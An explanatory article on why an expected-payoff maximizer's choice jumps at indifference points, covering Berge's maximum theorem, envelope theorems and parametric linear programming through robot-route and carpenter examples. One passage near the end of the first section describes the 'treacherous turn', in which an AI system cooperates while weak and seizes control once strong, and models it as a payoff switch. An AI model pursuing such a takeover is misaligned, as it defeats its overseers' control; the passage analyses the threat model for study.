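# Why optimal choices jump when payoffs change smoothly

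## The indifference point: a small change in the odds, a complete change of choice

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, company, robot or computer program, should choose when it is unsure what will result. Under the most common rule, the agent works out how good each option is on average and takes the best one. If it follows this rule exactly, a tiny change in its circumstances can completely change its choice. This happens at an indifference point, where two options are equally good. On one side of that point the agent always takes the first option, and on the other side it always takes the second.

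### Expected payoff

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. It can stand for money, but it can also stand for anything else the agent's goals include; philosophers and economists usually call it utility. The expected payoff of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in its entry on expected utility, gives the definition as

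EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here A is the option, o runs over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the payoff of o, and P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent takes A.

A maximizer is an agent that always takes an option with the highest expected payoff. The set of such options is the best-action set, which mathematicians call the argmax. It has one member unless several options tie, in which case a maximizer may take any of them.

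Real people often depart from this rule, and according to the encyclopedia the theory predicts many of their choices badly. Philosophers also dispute whether it is the right standard. A companion entry on rivals to expected utility, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of how to pursue one's ends rationally and sets out four challenges to it, including aversion to risk and goods that can't be measured on a single scale. The mathematics below applies to any agent that follows the rule, so how well it describes a particular person or machine depends largely on how closely they follow it.

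### The delivery robot

A delivery robot can carry a parcel by a safe route or by a shortcut. A parcel sent by the safe route is worth 6. A parcel sent by the shortcut is worth 10 if it gets through, because it arrives early, and minus 2 if it doesn't. Let p be the probability that the robot gets through by the shortcut.

The number p is a capability parameter, a number that measures some ability of the agent and can rise smoothly. Better cameras or wheels raise p, possibly by a thousandth at a time.

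The shortcut pays 10 with probability p and minus 2 with probability 1 − p, so its expected payoff is

10p − 2(1 − p) = 12p − 2

The safe route has a payoff of 6 whatever p is. The two options tie when 12p − 2 = 6, so the indifference point is p = 2/3.

Suppose that p is 0.66. The shortcut is then worth 5.92, less than the 6 from the safe route, so a maximizer never takes it. If the engineers improve the robot slightly and p becomes 0.67, the shortcut is worth 6.04 and the robot takes it every time. Out of a hundred parcels, it can expect 67 to get through, worth 670, and 33 to fail, worth −66, for a total of 604, compared with 600 by the safe route.

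The best value, meaning the expected payoff of the best action, has risen from 6 to 6.04. The robot has gone from never using the shortcut to always using it, and gains 0.04 per parcel. The shortcut's expected payoff rose by 0.12 between the two values of p, but the first 0.08 only brought it level with the safe route.

On a graph of expected payoff against p, the safe route is a horizontal line at 6, and the shortcut is a straight line that rises from −2 at p = 0 to 10 at p = 1. The lines cross at p = 2/3. The best value follows the higher line, so it is flat up to the crossing and then rises. It bends there but doesn't jump. The share of parcels sent by the shortcut, plotted against p, does jump, from zero below 2/3 to one above it. At exactly 2/3, the share could be anything, because both routes belong to the best-action set and the robot loses nothing by mixing them.

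The same pattern can arise with other numbers. Under the conditions of Berge's maximum theorem, a general result in mathematical analysis, the best achievable payoff changes continuously, but the optimal choice can jump. An agent that chooses with some randomness would shift gradually from one route to the other, whereas a maximizer switches abruptly.

### What the jump costs, and to whom

The action gap is the expected payoff of the best action minus that of the second-best. It is 0.08 at p = 0.66, zero at the indifference point and 0.04 at p = 0.67. Near the indifference point, a small change in p can switch the best action, but choosing the other action loses little. A robot that kept to the safe route at p = 0.67, for example, would lose only 0.04 per parcel.

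The change of choice may matter a great deal to somebody else. Suppose the safe route never loses a parcel. Customers then receive everything they order when p = 0.66, but lose a third of their parcels when the robot improves to p = 0.67. If the payoffs of 10 and minus 2 reflect everything the customers care about, they should accept this. If the payoffs reflect only what the delivery company earns, the customers have a legitimate complaint about the effects of an upgrade that the company had every reason to think harmless.

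The robot can also get better at the shortcut without its deliveries showing it. While p climbs from 0.30 to 0.66, the robot takes the same route as before and earns the same 6. Detecting the improvement would require testing the robot on the shortcut directly.

### What moves the indifference point

The value 2/3 depends on the three payoffs. In general, the tie comes at

p = (safe − failure) / (success − failure)

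which here is 8/12. Say the safe route becomes slightly more valuable, 6.1 instead of 6. The tie moves to 8.1/12, or 0.675, and a robot with p = 0.67 goes back to the safe route. Its ability has not changed at all. The agent can pass the indifference point because its ability moves, or the indifference point can pass the agent because the payoffs move.

The indifference point moves smoothly as the payoffs change, even though the choice at any fixed p flips when the point passes it. *Optimal Timing of Decisions* (2017) covers a more general case, in which an agent must decide when to stop waiting and act. The agent stops once some quantity passes the threshold at which the net gain from stopping is zero. Under suitable conditions, that threshold moves continuously as the parameters of the problem change.

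The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which changing the payoffs reverses the choice. A walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it has an expected value of 4, so the walker should take it. If the three payoffs change to 4, 2 and 8, taking it is worth 4 and leaving it has an expected value of 4.4, so the walker should leave it, although the outcomes still rank in the same order.

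The two acts tie when the chance of rain is 0.5 under the first payoffs and 2/3 under the second. The actual chance is 0.6, so the change in payoffs moved the indifference point from below the actual chance to above it, which is why the walker's best choice switched.

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the choice, since the unit and the zero of the scale are arbitrary. The figure of 0.04 therefore means little on its own. It is fairer to compare it with the difference between the payoffs for success and failure on the shortcut, which is 12, and 0.04 is about a third of one per cent of that.

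In this theory, p can be an objective chance or the agent's own degree of belief. A robot doesn't have access to its true chance of success, so it has to act on an estimate. If the true p is 0.60 and the robot's estimate is 0.70, it takes the shortcut expecting 6.4 and gets 5.2 on average. Its behaviour jumps when its estimate passes 2/3, which may happen before or after the true p does.

### Jumps in ability, in payoff and in choice

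People who discuss sudden changes in behaviour often fail to distinguish between jumps in an agent's ability, in the payoffs open to it, and in its choice. At p = 0.67, the robot's choice changed completely, although its ability rose by only 0.01 and the expected payoff of the shortcut by only 0.12.

In some cases, the best available reward jumps along with the choice. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024) describes an agent in a small grid of rooms, with a reward of 1 in the lower room and a reward of 10 in the upper room. To go up, the agent must cross a treadmill that runs against it. An agent faster than the treadmill gets across, while a slower one is pushed back and has to settle for the 1. If the agent's speed rises smoothly past the treadmill's, its best choice switches from down to up, much as the robot's does, but the reward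 it can reach also jumps from 1 to 10. Because the agent either gets across or doesn't, the two rooms are not nearly equal in value at any speed just below the switch.

*Nonsmooth optimal value and policy functions in mechanical systems* (2017) is a control engineering paper that covers the same situation in general terms, for machines with hard physical limits. The aim is to find the input with the lowest cost, which is equivalent to finding the one with the highest payoff. If the cost is discontinuous in the machine's state, the best value and the best choice are generally discontinuous too. In the robot's case, the payoffs are continuous and only the choice jumps.

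A large jump in ability can also leave the choice unchanged. If a refit raises the robot's p from 0.10 to 0.60, the robot still takes the safe route.

| Case | Ability | Payoffs | Best value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, p from 0.66 to 0.67 | Rises slightly | Shortcut from 5.92 to 6.04 | 6 to 6.04 | Switches to the shortcut |
| Robot, p from 0.10 to 0.60 | Jumps | Shortcut from −0.8 to 5.2 | 6 throughout | Stays on the safe route |
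| Robot, p from 0.40 to 0.90 | Jumps | Shortcut from 2.8 to 8.8 | 6 to 8.8 | Switches to the shortcut |
| Agent at the treadmill, speed just passes the belt's | Rises slightly | Reward within reach from 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 | Switches to the upper room |

An observer who sees only that an agent has switched cannot tell which of the three cases occurred. The change in the agent's best value helps distinguish them. A switch that leaves the agent hardly better off suggests a tie, while one that brings a large gain suggests a jump in ability or payoffs. However, this test depends on the agent's payoffs, which an observer may not know.

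### Where the question comes up

Economists see these jumps when a buyer, worker or firm chooses between distinct options and prices or odds change gradually. They also occur in control engineering, where the best setting for a motor or thruster can switch from one extreme to the other.

Researchers now study this question in reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns to obtain a higher numerical reward. Sutton and Barto stress in their textbook that the program has to discover which actions yield the most reward by trying them, and that an action may affect later rewards as well as the next one. The program learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or the probabilities of the actions, for each situation. The delivery robot faces only one situation, so its policy is a single choice of route. As Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement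 Learning*, the goal is the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, which makes this a case of maximizing expected utility, with reward as the payoff.

The same jump therefore exists in principle for the ideal policy. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) proves that the values of actions under optimal play change continuously with the reward, and argues that where actions tie or nearly tie, a tiny change in reward can switch the policy abruptly. Xu also attributes some of the erratic behaviour of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to such ties. This claim is less secure because it rests mostly on a reinterpretation of other teams' findings, along with some experiments in which Xu perturbed the rewards.

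Ingebrand and colleagues think indifference points are sparse. In their simplest example, the agent moves along a line and its reward is c times its position x. It should go right whenever c is positive and left whenever c is negative, so the best policy changes only at c = 0. They acknowledge that one could contrive a problem with many more such points, but say they do not come across this in practice. This is an impression from the tasks they work on, not a theorem.

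Trained agents sometimes change their behaviour suddenly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) compares agents of increasing capability on the proxy reward, which is used in training, and the true reward, which is what the designers care about. As the models grew larger, the proxy reward rose and the true reward fell, sometimes abruptly. The paper calls these abrupt drops phase transitions, and the agents' behaviour typically changed in kind at the same point. These may not be indifference points, because model size is only a rough measure of ability, as the paper notes, and ability could have jumped even though size increased steadily.

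The highest-stakes debate is about whether an advanced AI system could behave well for a long time and then suddenly stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named one such scenario the treacherous turn, in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once it is too strong for anyone to stop. *Treacherous Turn*, a page on LessWrong, a forum that often discusses AI risk, gives several reasons for this pattern. One is that past some level of capability the system can take what it wants by force. This resembles the treadmill, since a new payoff comes within reach. Another is that the system does better by trading with others below the threshold and by other means above it. This resembles the robot, since the system is choosing between two options. If cooperation replaces the safe route and an attempt to seize control replaces the shortcut, a maximizer with the robot's payoffs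 would always cooperate when the attempt has a 0.66 probability of success and never when it has a 0.67 probability.

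## Why the best value is continuous and the best action is not

When the delivery robot's chance of success passed 2/3, the slope of its best value changed slightly, while its route changed completely. In 1959 the French mathematician Claude Berge proved a general result behind this pattern, now usually called the maximum theorem. If the payoffs and the available options change continuously, so does the best achievable payoff, but the option that achieves it may jump.

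Berge published the theorem in a book on topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with continuity. Wilkins (2018) points out in *Historical Note on Berge's Maximum Theorem* that the economist Gérard Debreu interpreted it economically in the same year. Debreu asked how an agent's best actions and greatest gain change with its environment, which limits the actions it can take.

### The theorem

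Let θ be the parameter that changes, such as the robot's chance of success. Let Γ(θ) be the set of options open to the agent at θ, and f(x, θ) the payoff of option x. The best value and the best-action set are then

v(θ) = the maximum of f(x, θ) over all x in Γ(θ)

X*(θ) = all x in Γ(θ) for which f(x, θ) = v(θ)

Oyama (2025) states the theorem in the lecture notes *Correspondences*. If f is jointly continuous in x and θ, and Γ(θ) is nonempty and compact for every θ and varies continuously with θ, then v is continuous, and X* is upper hemicontinuous, with X*(θ) nonempty and compact for every θ.

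A set of points on a line or in space is compact if it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. Any finite list of options is compact. Without compactness, there may be no best option. For example, there is no largest number below 1. The option set varies continuously if a small change in θ neither creates an option far from all the existing ones nor removes an option without leaving a close substitute.

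Upper hemicontinuity, which Oyama and many others call upper semicontinuity, is a weaker kind of continuity for sets. The best-action set is upper hemicontinuous at θ if, for any margin around it, however thin, all the best actions at parameter values close enough to θ lie inside that margin. The nearby sets don't have to fill the margin, so the set can suddenly lose members as the parameter moves away from θ.

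When the robot's two routes tie, both belong to the best-action set, and any increase or decrease in p, however small, removes one of them. Xu applies the theorem to the best action in each situation of a sequential problem and identifies this sudden shrinking of the set as a main source of unstable policies.

An action that is clearly worse can't enter the set of best actions until its payoff catches up. At p = 0.30 the shortcut is worth 1.6, which is 4.4 less than the safe route. Its payoff rises by 12 for each unit of p, so p has to rise by 4.4/12, or about 0.37, before the two are equal. As p changes smoothly, a maximizer therefore switches only to an action whose payoff has already caught up with that of its current choice.

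### Why the theorem holds

Suppose the list of options is fixed and finite, the best option is worth v, and a small change in θ moves every payoff by at most ε. The option that was best is still worth at least v − ε, and no option is now worth more than v + ε, so the best value has moved by at most ε. Any option that was worse than the best one by more than 2ε is still worse than it, because the gap between them can shrink by at most 2ε.

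The general proof needs more care because the available options may change with θ. Take a sequence of parameter values θ₁, θ₂, … that approaches θ, and let xₘ be a best option at θₘ. Because the option sets are compact and vary continuously, a subsequence of the xₘ converges to a point x̄ that is available at θ. Payoffs are continuous, so v(θₘ) approaches f(x̄, θ) along this subsequence, and f(x̄, θ) can't exceed v(θ). Therefore the best value at θ can't be suddenly lower than the best values nearby.

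The best value can't be suddenly higher at θ either. Take an option that is best at θ. Since options don't vanish without close substitutes, each nearby θₘ offers something close to it, with a payoff close to v(θ), and the best value at θₘ is at least as large as that payoff. So the values v(θₘ) approach v(θ), which means that f(x̄, θ) equals v(θ) and x̄ is one of the best options at θ. Best options at nearby parameter values can therefore only close in on options that are best at θ, as upper hemicontinuity requires.

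The condition on the option set is easy to violate. Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, gives an example in which the agent picks a point in the plane. The point must lie no further left than −1, on or below the horizontal axis, and on or above a line through the origin that slopes upward at an angle θ. For any θ above zero, the allowed points form a triangle to the left of the origin. When θ reaches zero, the line lies along the axis, and the agent can choose any point on the axis from −1 rightward. If the agent wants to get as far right as possible but cannot go past 1, its best value jumps from 0 to 1. The treadmill is a similar case, because the number of rooms the agent can reach changes from one to two as the agent's speed passes the belt's.

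### When the choice is continuous too

If only one option is best at θ, the choice is continuous there. The margin around the best-action set then surrounds a single point, so all the best actions at nearby parameter values must be close to it. If each parameter value in a range has a unique best option, the choice is continuous throughout that range. The robot's two routes are separate points with nothing between them, so its choice can't change within such a range. It changes only at p = 2/3, where both routes are best.

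The condition is more useful when the options form a continuum. Suppose the option set is convex, meaning that anything halfway between two options is also an option. Suppose also that the payoff is strictly concave in the option, meaning that the payoff halfway between two different options is always higher than the average of their payoffs. Then two different options can't tie for best, because the one halfway between them would be better than both. The best option is therefore always unique, and under Berge's conditions it changes continuously as payoffs change.

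Salas's notes open with a case of this kind, from the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. Two firms sell the same good, and the price falls as their total output rises. Each unit costs 2 to make, and the price is 10 minus total output. A firm that makes q units while its rival makes r earns (8 − q − r) × q, which is strictly concave in q. Its best output is (8 − r)/2 when r is below 8, and zero otherwise. If the rival's output rises from 4 to 5, the firm's best output falls from 2 to 1.5. The best output reaches zero at r = 8 and stays there as r increases, so its graph has a bend but no jump.

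The choice can jump if concavity is not strict. In another example from Salas, an agent picks y between 0 and 1 and earns θ × y. The payoff is a straight line in y, so the best choice is 0 when θ is negative, 1 when θ is positive, and any y when θ = 0. The endpoints 0 and 1 are the simplest case of the corners in linear programs.

If the options come in whole units, the choice has to jump, but the jumps can be small. Sah and Zhao (1990), in *Some envelope theorems for integer and discrete choice variables*, studied choices such as the number of plants a firm builds or children a couple has. They assumed that each further unit adds less to the payoff than the one before, which is the whole-number version of strict concavity. They showed that at most two numbers can then tie for best, and that these are always consecutive. In their example the payoff is −(n − θ)², so the best n is the whole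 number closest to θ. As θ rises, the best n increases one unit at a time, switching from 1 to 2 as θ passes 1.5.

### Two peaks

The choice can also leap a long way when every intermediate option is available. Oyama (2025), in *Envelope Theorem*, gives a payoff curve with two peaks:

f(x, q) = −x⁴/4 − qx³/3 + x²/2 + qx − 1/4

The action x varies continuously, and q is a parameter between −1 and 1. The slope of the payoff curve in x is −(x + 1)(x + q)(x − 1). For q strictly between −1 and 1, the curve has peaks at x = −1 and x = 1 and a valley between them at x = −q. The left peak has height −2q/3 and the right peak 2q/3.

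When q is negative the left peak is higher, and when q is positive the right one is. At q = 0 both peaks have height zero, and the lowest point between them has height −1/4. As q increases through zero, the best value, (2/3)|q|, falls to zero and rises again without a jump, but the best setting of the dial jumps from −1 to 1.

At q = −0.01 the right peak is only 0.013 lower than the left one, and a change of 0.02 in q makes the right peak the higher one. The best setting of the dial then jumps from −1 to 1, although every setting in between is available. The halfway setting, 0, is worse than either peak throughout the change, so it is never the best choice and the payoff is not strictly concave. Such a payoff can arise when two approaches each work well if carried through but a compromise between them works badly.

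### Straight-line payoffs and the number of switches

When the payoffs for success and failure are fixed, an option's expected payoff is a straight line in the probability p.

The best value is then the upper edge of a collection of straight lines, so it is piecewise linear, made of straight segments joined at bends. It is also convex, which means that its value halfway between two parameter values is never more than the average of its values at the two ends. This is because the option that is best at the halfway point has a payoff there equal to the average of its payoffs at the two ends, and the best value at each end is at least as high as that option's payoff.

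Each option is best on at most one interval. If an option's line is at or above every other line at two values of p, it is at or above them at every value in between. So once a maximizer switches away from an option as p rises, it never switches back. With n options there are at most n − 1 switches as p goes from 0 to 1, and each switch is to an option whose line has a greater slope.

Suppose the delivery robot has a third route, over a frozen lake, which also succeeds with probability p. Success there is worth 14 and failure −14, so the expected payoff is 28p − 14. The robot takes the safe route until p = 2/3, the shortcut from there to p = 3/4, and the lake after that. Three options allow at most two switches, but there can be fewer. If failure on the lake were worth −8 instead, the expected payoff would be 22p − 8, which exceeds the safe route's 6 once p is above about 0.64. The robot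 would then switch directly from the safe route to the lake and never use the shortcut.

The limit of n − 1 switches depends on the payoff lines being straight. Suppose an option pays 13 if exactly one of two independent attempts succeeds and 1 otherwise. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected payoff is 1 + 24p(1 − p), which is above 6 only when p is between about 0.30 and 0.70. As p rises from 0 to 1, an agent choosing between this option and a certain 6 would switch to it near 0.30 and back near 0.70, making two switches with only two options.

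### The kink in the best value

The bend at a switch follows from the envelope theorem, a standard tool in economics for finding how fast the best value changes. If v has a well-defined slope at θ, that slope equals the slope of f(x, θ) in θ with x held fixed at any option that is best there. Changes in the agent's choice add nothing to the slope.

Oyama fixes an option x̄ that is best at θ and considers its payoff minus the best value as the parameter varies. This difference is never positive and is zero at θ, so it reaches its maximum there. Its slope at θ must therefore be zero, which means the payoff and the best value have the same slope. The argument doesn't involve distances between options or small changes of choice. Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, showed that the formula holds for any set of options wherever the best value has a slope,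 so it applies to choosing between two routes as well as to setting a dial.

At the robot's indifference point, p = 2/3, both routes are best. The safe route's payoff has slope 0 and the shortcut's has slope 12, so the graph of the best value has a kink there, where its slope jumps from 0 to 12. An extra 0.01 of p adds nothing to the best value just below 2/3 but adds 0.12 just above it. In the two-peak example, the slopes at the tie are −2/3 and 2/3.

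Sah and Zhao proved that, in their setting, the best value always has a left and a right slope, and that it has a kink exactly where the payoffs of the tied options have different slopes. At a kink, the right slope is larger because the option whose payoff rises faster takes over. *First and Second-Order Directional Derivatives of a Max-Type Function* explains John Danskin's formula, which extends this result to several parameters. Whichever direction the parameters move in, the best value changes at the highest rate among the tied options.

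A kink in the best value usually occurs where the best action switches, but each can occur without the other. If one option always pays 0 and another pays q³, the agent switches at q = 0, but the best value has no kink because both payoffs are flat at that point. Oyama also cites a constructed example in which the best option is always unique and moves continuously, yet the best value has a kink. That can't happen if the payoff's slope in the parameter is continuous.

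### What a wrong choice costs

The same slopes determine how much an agent loses by choosing the wrong action near a tie. If two straight-line payoffs cross at p*, an agent that chooses the wrong action at p loses |p − p*| times the difference in slopes. The loss is 12 × |p − 2/3| for the robot and (4/3)|q| in the two-peak example. In both cases, it approaches zero as the parameter approaches the tie.

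Similarly, if an agent estimates each option's payoff to within ε, the option it picks is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the errors can overstate the chosen option's payoff by at most ε and understate the best option's payoff by at most ε. The chosen option may still be very different from the best one. *Sequential Stability of the Value Function and the Solution Mapping* (2026) studies the general version of this problem, in which approximations replace both the payoffs and the option sets.

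These limits all concern the agent's own payoff. Berge's theorem puts no limit on how far two tied options can differ in anything the payoff leaves out. In Salas's example with payoff θ × y, a leader first sets θ, then the agent, called the follower, picks y. The leader's cost is |θ| + y. When θ is just below zero, the follower picks 0 and the leader's cost is almost nothing. When θ is just above zero, the follower picks 1 and the leader's cost is just over 1, though the follower has gained next to nothing from the change. If the leader's cost were |θ| + 1000y, it would jump by about 1000, and the follower would behave exactly the same.

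Whether the leader has a best plan also depends on how it expects the follower to break ties. At θ = 0 the follower is indifferent between values of y, so the leader's cost could be anything from 0 to 1. If the leader assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the best plan is θ = 0. If it assumes the worst, no plan is best, because any θ just below zero can be improved on by moving closer to zero, but at zero the cost may be 1. Anyone who depends on a maximizer's choice is therefore safer keeping some distance from ties.

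### A steep payoff is not a jump

A payoff can rise so fast that it looks like a jump on a graph. Suppose the robot's shortcut has 20 steps, such as kerbs and crossings, and failing any one of them ruins the delivery. If the robot gets through each step independently with probability r, its chance of completing the shortcut is p = r²⁰.

Raising the success rate per step, r, from 0.97 to 0.99 raises the chance that all 20 steps succeed, p, from 0.54 to 0.82. The increase in p is large because the failure rate per step falls from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, and the effect compounds over 20 steps. The rise in p is still continuous. A steep rise differs from a jump in that its effect shrinks towards zero as the change in the parameter does. Increasing r by 0.0002, a hundredth as much, raises p by about 0.0027, which is also about a hundredth as much.

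The choice of route is not continuous in r. The two routes tie at p = 2/3, where r is about 0.97993. When r rises from 0.9799 to 0.98, p rises from 0.6662 to 0.6676 and the shortcut's payoff from 5.995 to 6.011, but the share of parcels sent by the shortcut jumps from 0 to 100%. Any smaller increase in r that crosses the tie has the same effect on the share.

| Reliability per step | Chance of success | Payoff of shortcut | Best value | Route | Parcels lost |
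|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.970 | 0.54 | 4.53 | 6 | Safe | None |
| 0.975 | 0.60 | 5.23 | 6 | Safe | None |
| 0.980 | 0.67 | 6.01 | 6.01 | Shortcut | 33% |
| 0.985 | 0.74 | 6.87 | 6.87 | Shortcut | 26% |
| 0.990 | 0.82 | 7.81 | 7.81 | Shortcut | 18% |

Longer tasks make the rise steeper. With 100 steps, the same improvement in r raises the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.37, about sevenfold. But the slope of rⁿ is never more than n, so for any fixed number of steps p is still continuous in r. The steepness affects how soon the robot reaches its indifference point as r improves.

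The last column of the table assumes, as before, that the safe route never loses a parcel. Once the robot switches to the shortcut, its losses fall gradually as r improves.

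## Corner solutions in linear programs

The delivery robot chose between two routes, but many decisions are about amounts, such as how many hours to spend on each of several jobs, so the possible choices form a continuum. The best choice can still jump, as it did in the two-peak example. It can also jump when the payoff has no peaks, as in a linear program, where the payoff is a weighted sum of the amounts and each limit caps another weighted sum of them.

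### A carpenter's week

A carpenter has four working days and six planks a week. A stool takes one day and one plank, and a table takes one day and three planks. A table earns 1 unit of profit, which could be a hundred euros, and a stool earns c. If x is the number of stools and y the number of tables, the problem is to

maximize cx + y, subject to x + y ≤ 4, x + 3y ≤ 6, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

Fractions make sense here, because half a table a week is one table every two weeks.

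On a graph with stools on the horizontal axis and tables on the vertical axis, the allowed plans form a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 2). The plan (3, 1) uses all the days and planks. The plan (4, 0) leaves two planks unused, and (0, 2) leaves two days unused. The best corner depends on c.

| Profit on a stool | Best plan | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| c below 1/3 | (0, 2) | 2 |
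| c between 1/3 and 1 | (3, 1) | 3c + 1 |
| c above 1 | (4, 0) | 4c |

The first two plans both earn 2 when c = 1/3, and the last two both earn 4 when c = 1, so the best value never jumps, although the best plan does. If the profit on a stool rises from 0.33 to 0.34, the best plan changes from two tables a week to three stools and one table, which earns 0.02 more. By the envelope theorem, the slope of the best value with respect to c is the number of stools in the best plan, so it rises from 0 to 3 at c = 1/3 and from 3 to 4 at c = 1.

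### Why some corner is always best

Every allowed plan is a weighted average of the corners. For example, the plan (2, 1) is two thirds of (3, 1), one sixth of (0, 2) and one sixth of (0, 0). Because the payoff is a weighted sum of the amounts, the payoff of (2, 1) is the same weighted average of the payoffs at those corners. When c = 0.5, the corner payoffs are 2.5, 2 and 0, and their weighted average is 2. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so no plan has a higher payoff than the best corner.

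The argument assumes that the region is bounded. Lahiri's *Continuity in Parametric Linear Programming* (2024) gives the general results for problems in which no amount can be negative. If the region is bounded, the best plans are exactly the weighted averages of the best corners. If it is unbounded, there may be no best plan, but if there is one, some corner is also best.

When two adjacent corners tie for optimal, every point on the edge between them is therefore optimal too. At c = 1, both (3, 1) and (4, 0) earn 4, and so does any mixture of them, such as 3.5 stools and half a table. With three products the region is a solid, and if all the corners of a face tie for optimal, the whole face is optimal. As c passes 1, the optimal choice jumps from one end of the edge to the other, so the size of the jump is the length of the edge.

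A maximizer therefore only has to compare a finite number of corners instead of the whole continuum of plans. Each corner's payoff is a straight line in c, so as c rises the carpenter never returns to a plan after leaving it, just as the robot never returns to a route.

### Cones of optimality

An arrow pointing in the direction (c, 1) represents the profits. All the plans that earn a given profit lie on a line at right angles to the arrow. The best plan is the last point of the region that this line touches as it slides in the arrow's direction. When c rises, the arrow turns clockwise and the line tilts with it. The best plan stays at the same corner until the line lies along an edge, and then jumps to the other end of that edge.

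Each limit has an arrow too, at right angles to its edge and pointing out of the region. The arrow for days is (1, 1) and the arrow for planks is (1, 3). The corner (3, 1), where the two edges meet, is best when the profit arrow lies between these two, meaning that

(c, 1) = a × (1, 1) + b × (1, 3), with a and b not negative

Solving this gives a = (3c − 1)/2 and b = (1 − c)/2, and neither is negative when c is between 1/3 and 1. The payoff cx + y equals a(x + y) + b(x + 3y). Since x + y is at most 4 and x + 3y is at most 6, no plan can have a payoff above 4a + 6b for these values of c. The plan (3, 1) is best because it reaches both limits and so has exactly that payoff.

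The profit arrows for which a given corner is best form a cone, here a wedge with its tip at the origin. The cones of the four corners fill the plane and overlap only along their borders. The cone of (0, 0) contains only arrows with no positive component, so making nothing is never best while tables earn a profit. The optimum jumps when the profit arrow crosses from one cone into the next. Blunt corners have narrow cones. The wedge for (3, 1) is about 27 degrees wide, while the wedge for (4, 0) is 135 degrees wide. A region with many blunt corners close together has an almost smooth boundary, and its optimum moves in many short jumps.

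In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) apply the same geometry to policies instead of plans. In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) note that a reward maximizer's response does not vary continuously with its reward.

### Listing the ranges

Parametric linear programming, which dates from the 1950s, is the study of how the solution changes as a number in the problem changes. In *Parametric Objective Function (Part 1)*, Saaty and Gass (1954) let each weight in the payoff depend on a parameter λ and showed how to find the values of λ for which a given solution is best. They used the simplex method, which solves a linear program by moving from corner to corner along edges for as long as the payoff improves.

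In the carpenter's case, the procedure could start at c = 0 with the plan (0, 2). Moving along the edge to (3, 1) trades one table for three stools, which is better once 3c exceeds 1, so the range for (0, 2) ends at c = 1/3. Moving from (3, 1) to (4, 0) trades one table for one stool, which is better once c exceeds 1. No edge from (4, 0) leads to a better plan at any higher c, so the list is complete. Checking neighbouring corners is enough because, in a linear program, a corner at least as good as all its neighbours is optimal over the whole region.

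Saaty and Gass found that, barring degenerate cases, each solution is best over one interval of λ, and neighbouring intervals share a single point, the indifference point. *The computational algorithm for the parametric objective function* (Gass and Saaty, 1955) applied the idea to a problem with two objectives, listing every solution that becomes best as the relative weight of the objectives changes. *Parametric Objective Function (Part 2)* (Gass and Saaty, 1955) outlined the version with several parameters.

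The number of ranges can be very large. *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters* (Istace, Derval et al., 2026) cites a 1980 result by Murty, who constructed problems with n variables and a single parameter that have 2ⁿ ranges, or over a million with 20 variables. Most practical problems presumably have far fewer, but there is no useful general bound on the number of indifference points in terms of the number of activities.

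### Changing a limit instead of the payoff

Suppose c stays at 0.5 and the carpenter works 5 per cent faster on everything. He now does 4.2 days' work in four days, so the first limit becomes x + y ≤ 4.2, and the best plan slides from (3, 1) to (3.3, 0.9). The edge for days has shifted outward without tilting, so the corner where it meets the edge for planks has moved slightly along the planks edge. The profit arrow hasn't turned and lies in the same cone as before.

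The best plan changes without jumps as the limit on days rises. If the carpenter has L effective days, the best plan is L tables for L up to 2. From L = 2 to L = 6 it is (3L − 6)/2 stools and (6 − L)/2 tables, so each extra day adds one and a half stools and removes half a table. At L = 6, six stools use all the planks, so working any faster changes nothing. An extra day adds 1 to the best value up to L = 2, 0.25 from there to L = 6, and nothing after that. The 0.25 is the number a from the cone calculation at c = 0.5, and at that rate the extra 0.2 of a day raises the best value by 0.05.

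An ability that loosens a constraint therefore changes the optimal plan gradually, while one that changes the relative value of activities can make the plan jump. For example, a carpenter who learned to make better stools, worth 0.34 instead of 0.33, would change the plan far more than one who became 5 per cent faster.

Mangasarian and Shiau (1987), in *Lipschitz Continuity of Solutions of Linear Inequalities, Programs and Complementarity Problems*, proved the general result. Take two versions of a linear program that differ only in their limits, and suppose that both have a best plan. Then for every best plan x in the first version there is a best plan x′ in the second such that

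largest change in any amount ≤ K × size of the change in the limits

The constant K depends only on the coefficients in the limits, which for the carpenter are the days and planks that each product takes. It doesn't depend on the payoff or the sizes of the limits, and the result holds even if the set of best plans is unbounded. Mangasarian and Shiau also show that no such constant exists for changes in the payoff. In their example, the goal is to maximize (1 + δ)x₁ + x₂ when the two amounts can add up to at most 1. The solution is (0, 1) when δ is just below zero and (1, 0) when it is just above, so no constant K could work.

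The theorem guarantees only that some nearby plan is best. If c = 1, a carpenter who makes four stools and gets an extra 0.2 of a day could switch to 3.3 stools and 0.9 tables, which earns as much as 4.2 stools. The theorem's constant can also be large. Suppose a table took 1.01 planks instead of 3, the carpenter had 4.01 planks, and a stool earned 0.995. The best plan with four days would still be three stools and one table, but another hundredth of a day would change it to 4.01 stools and no tables. The best plan would change very quickly as the time available increased, but it would not jump.

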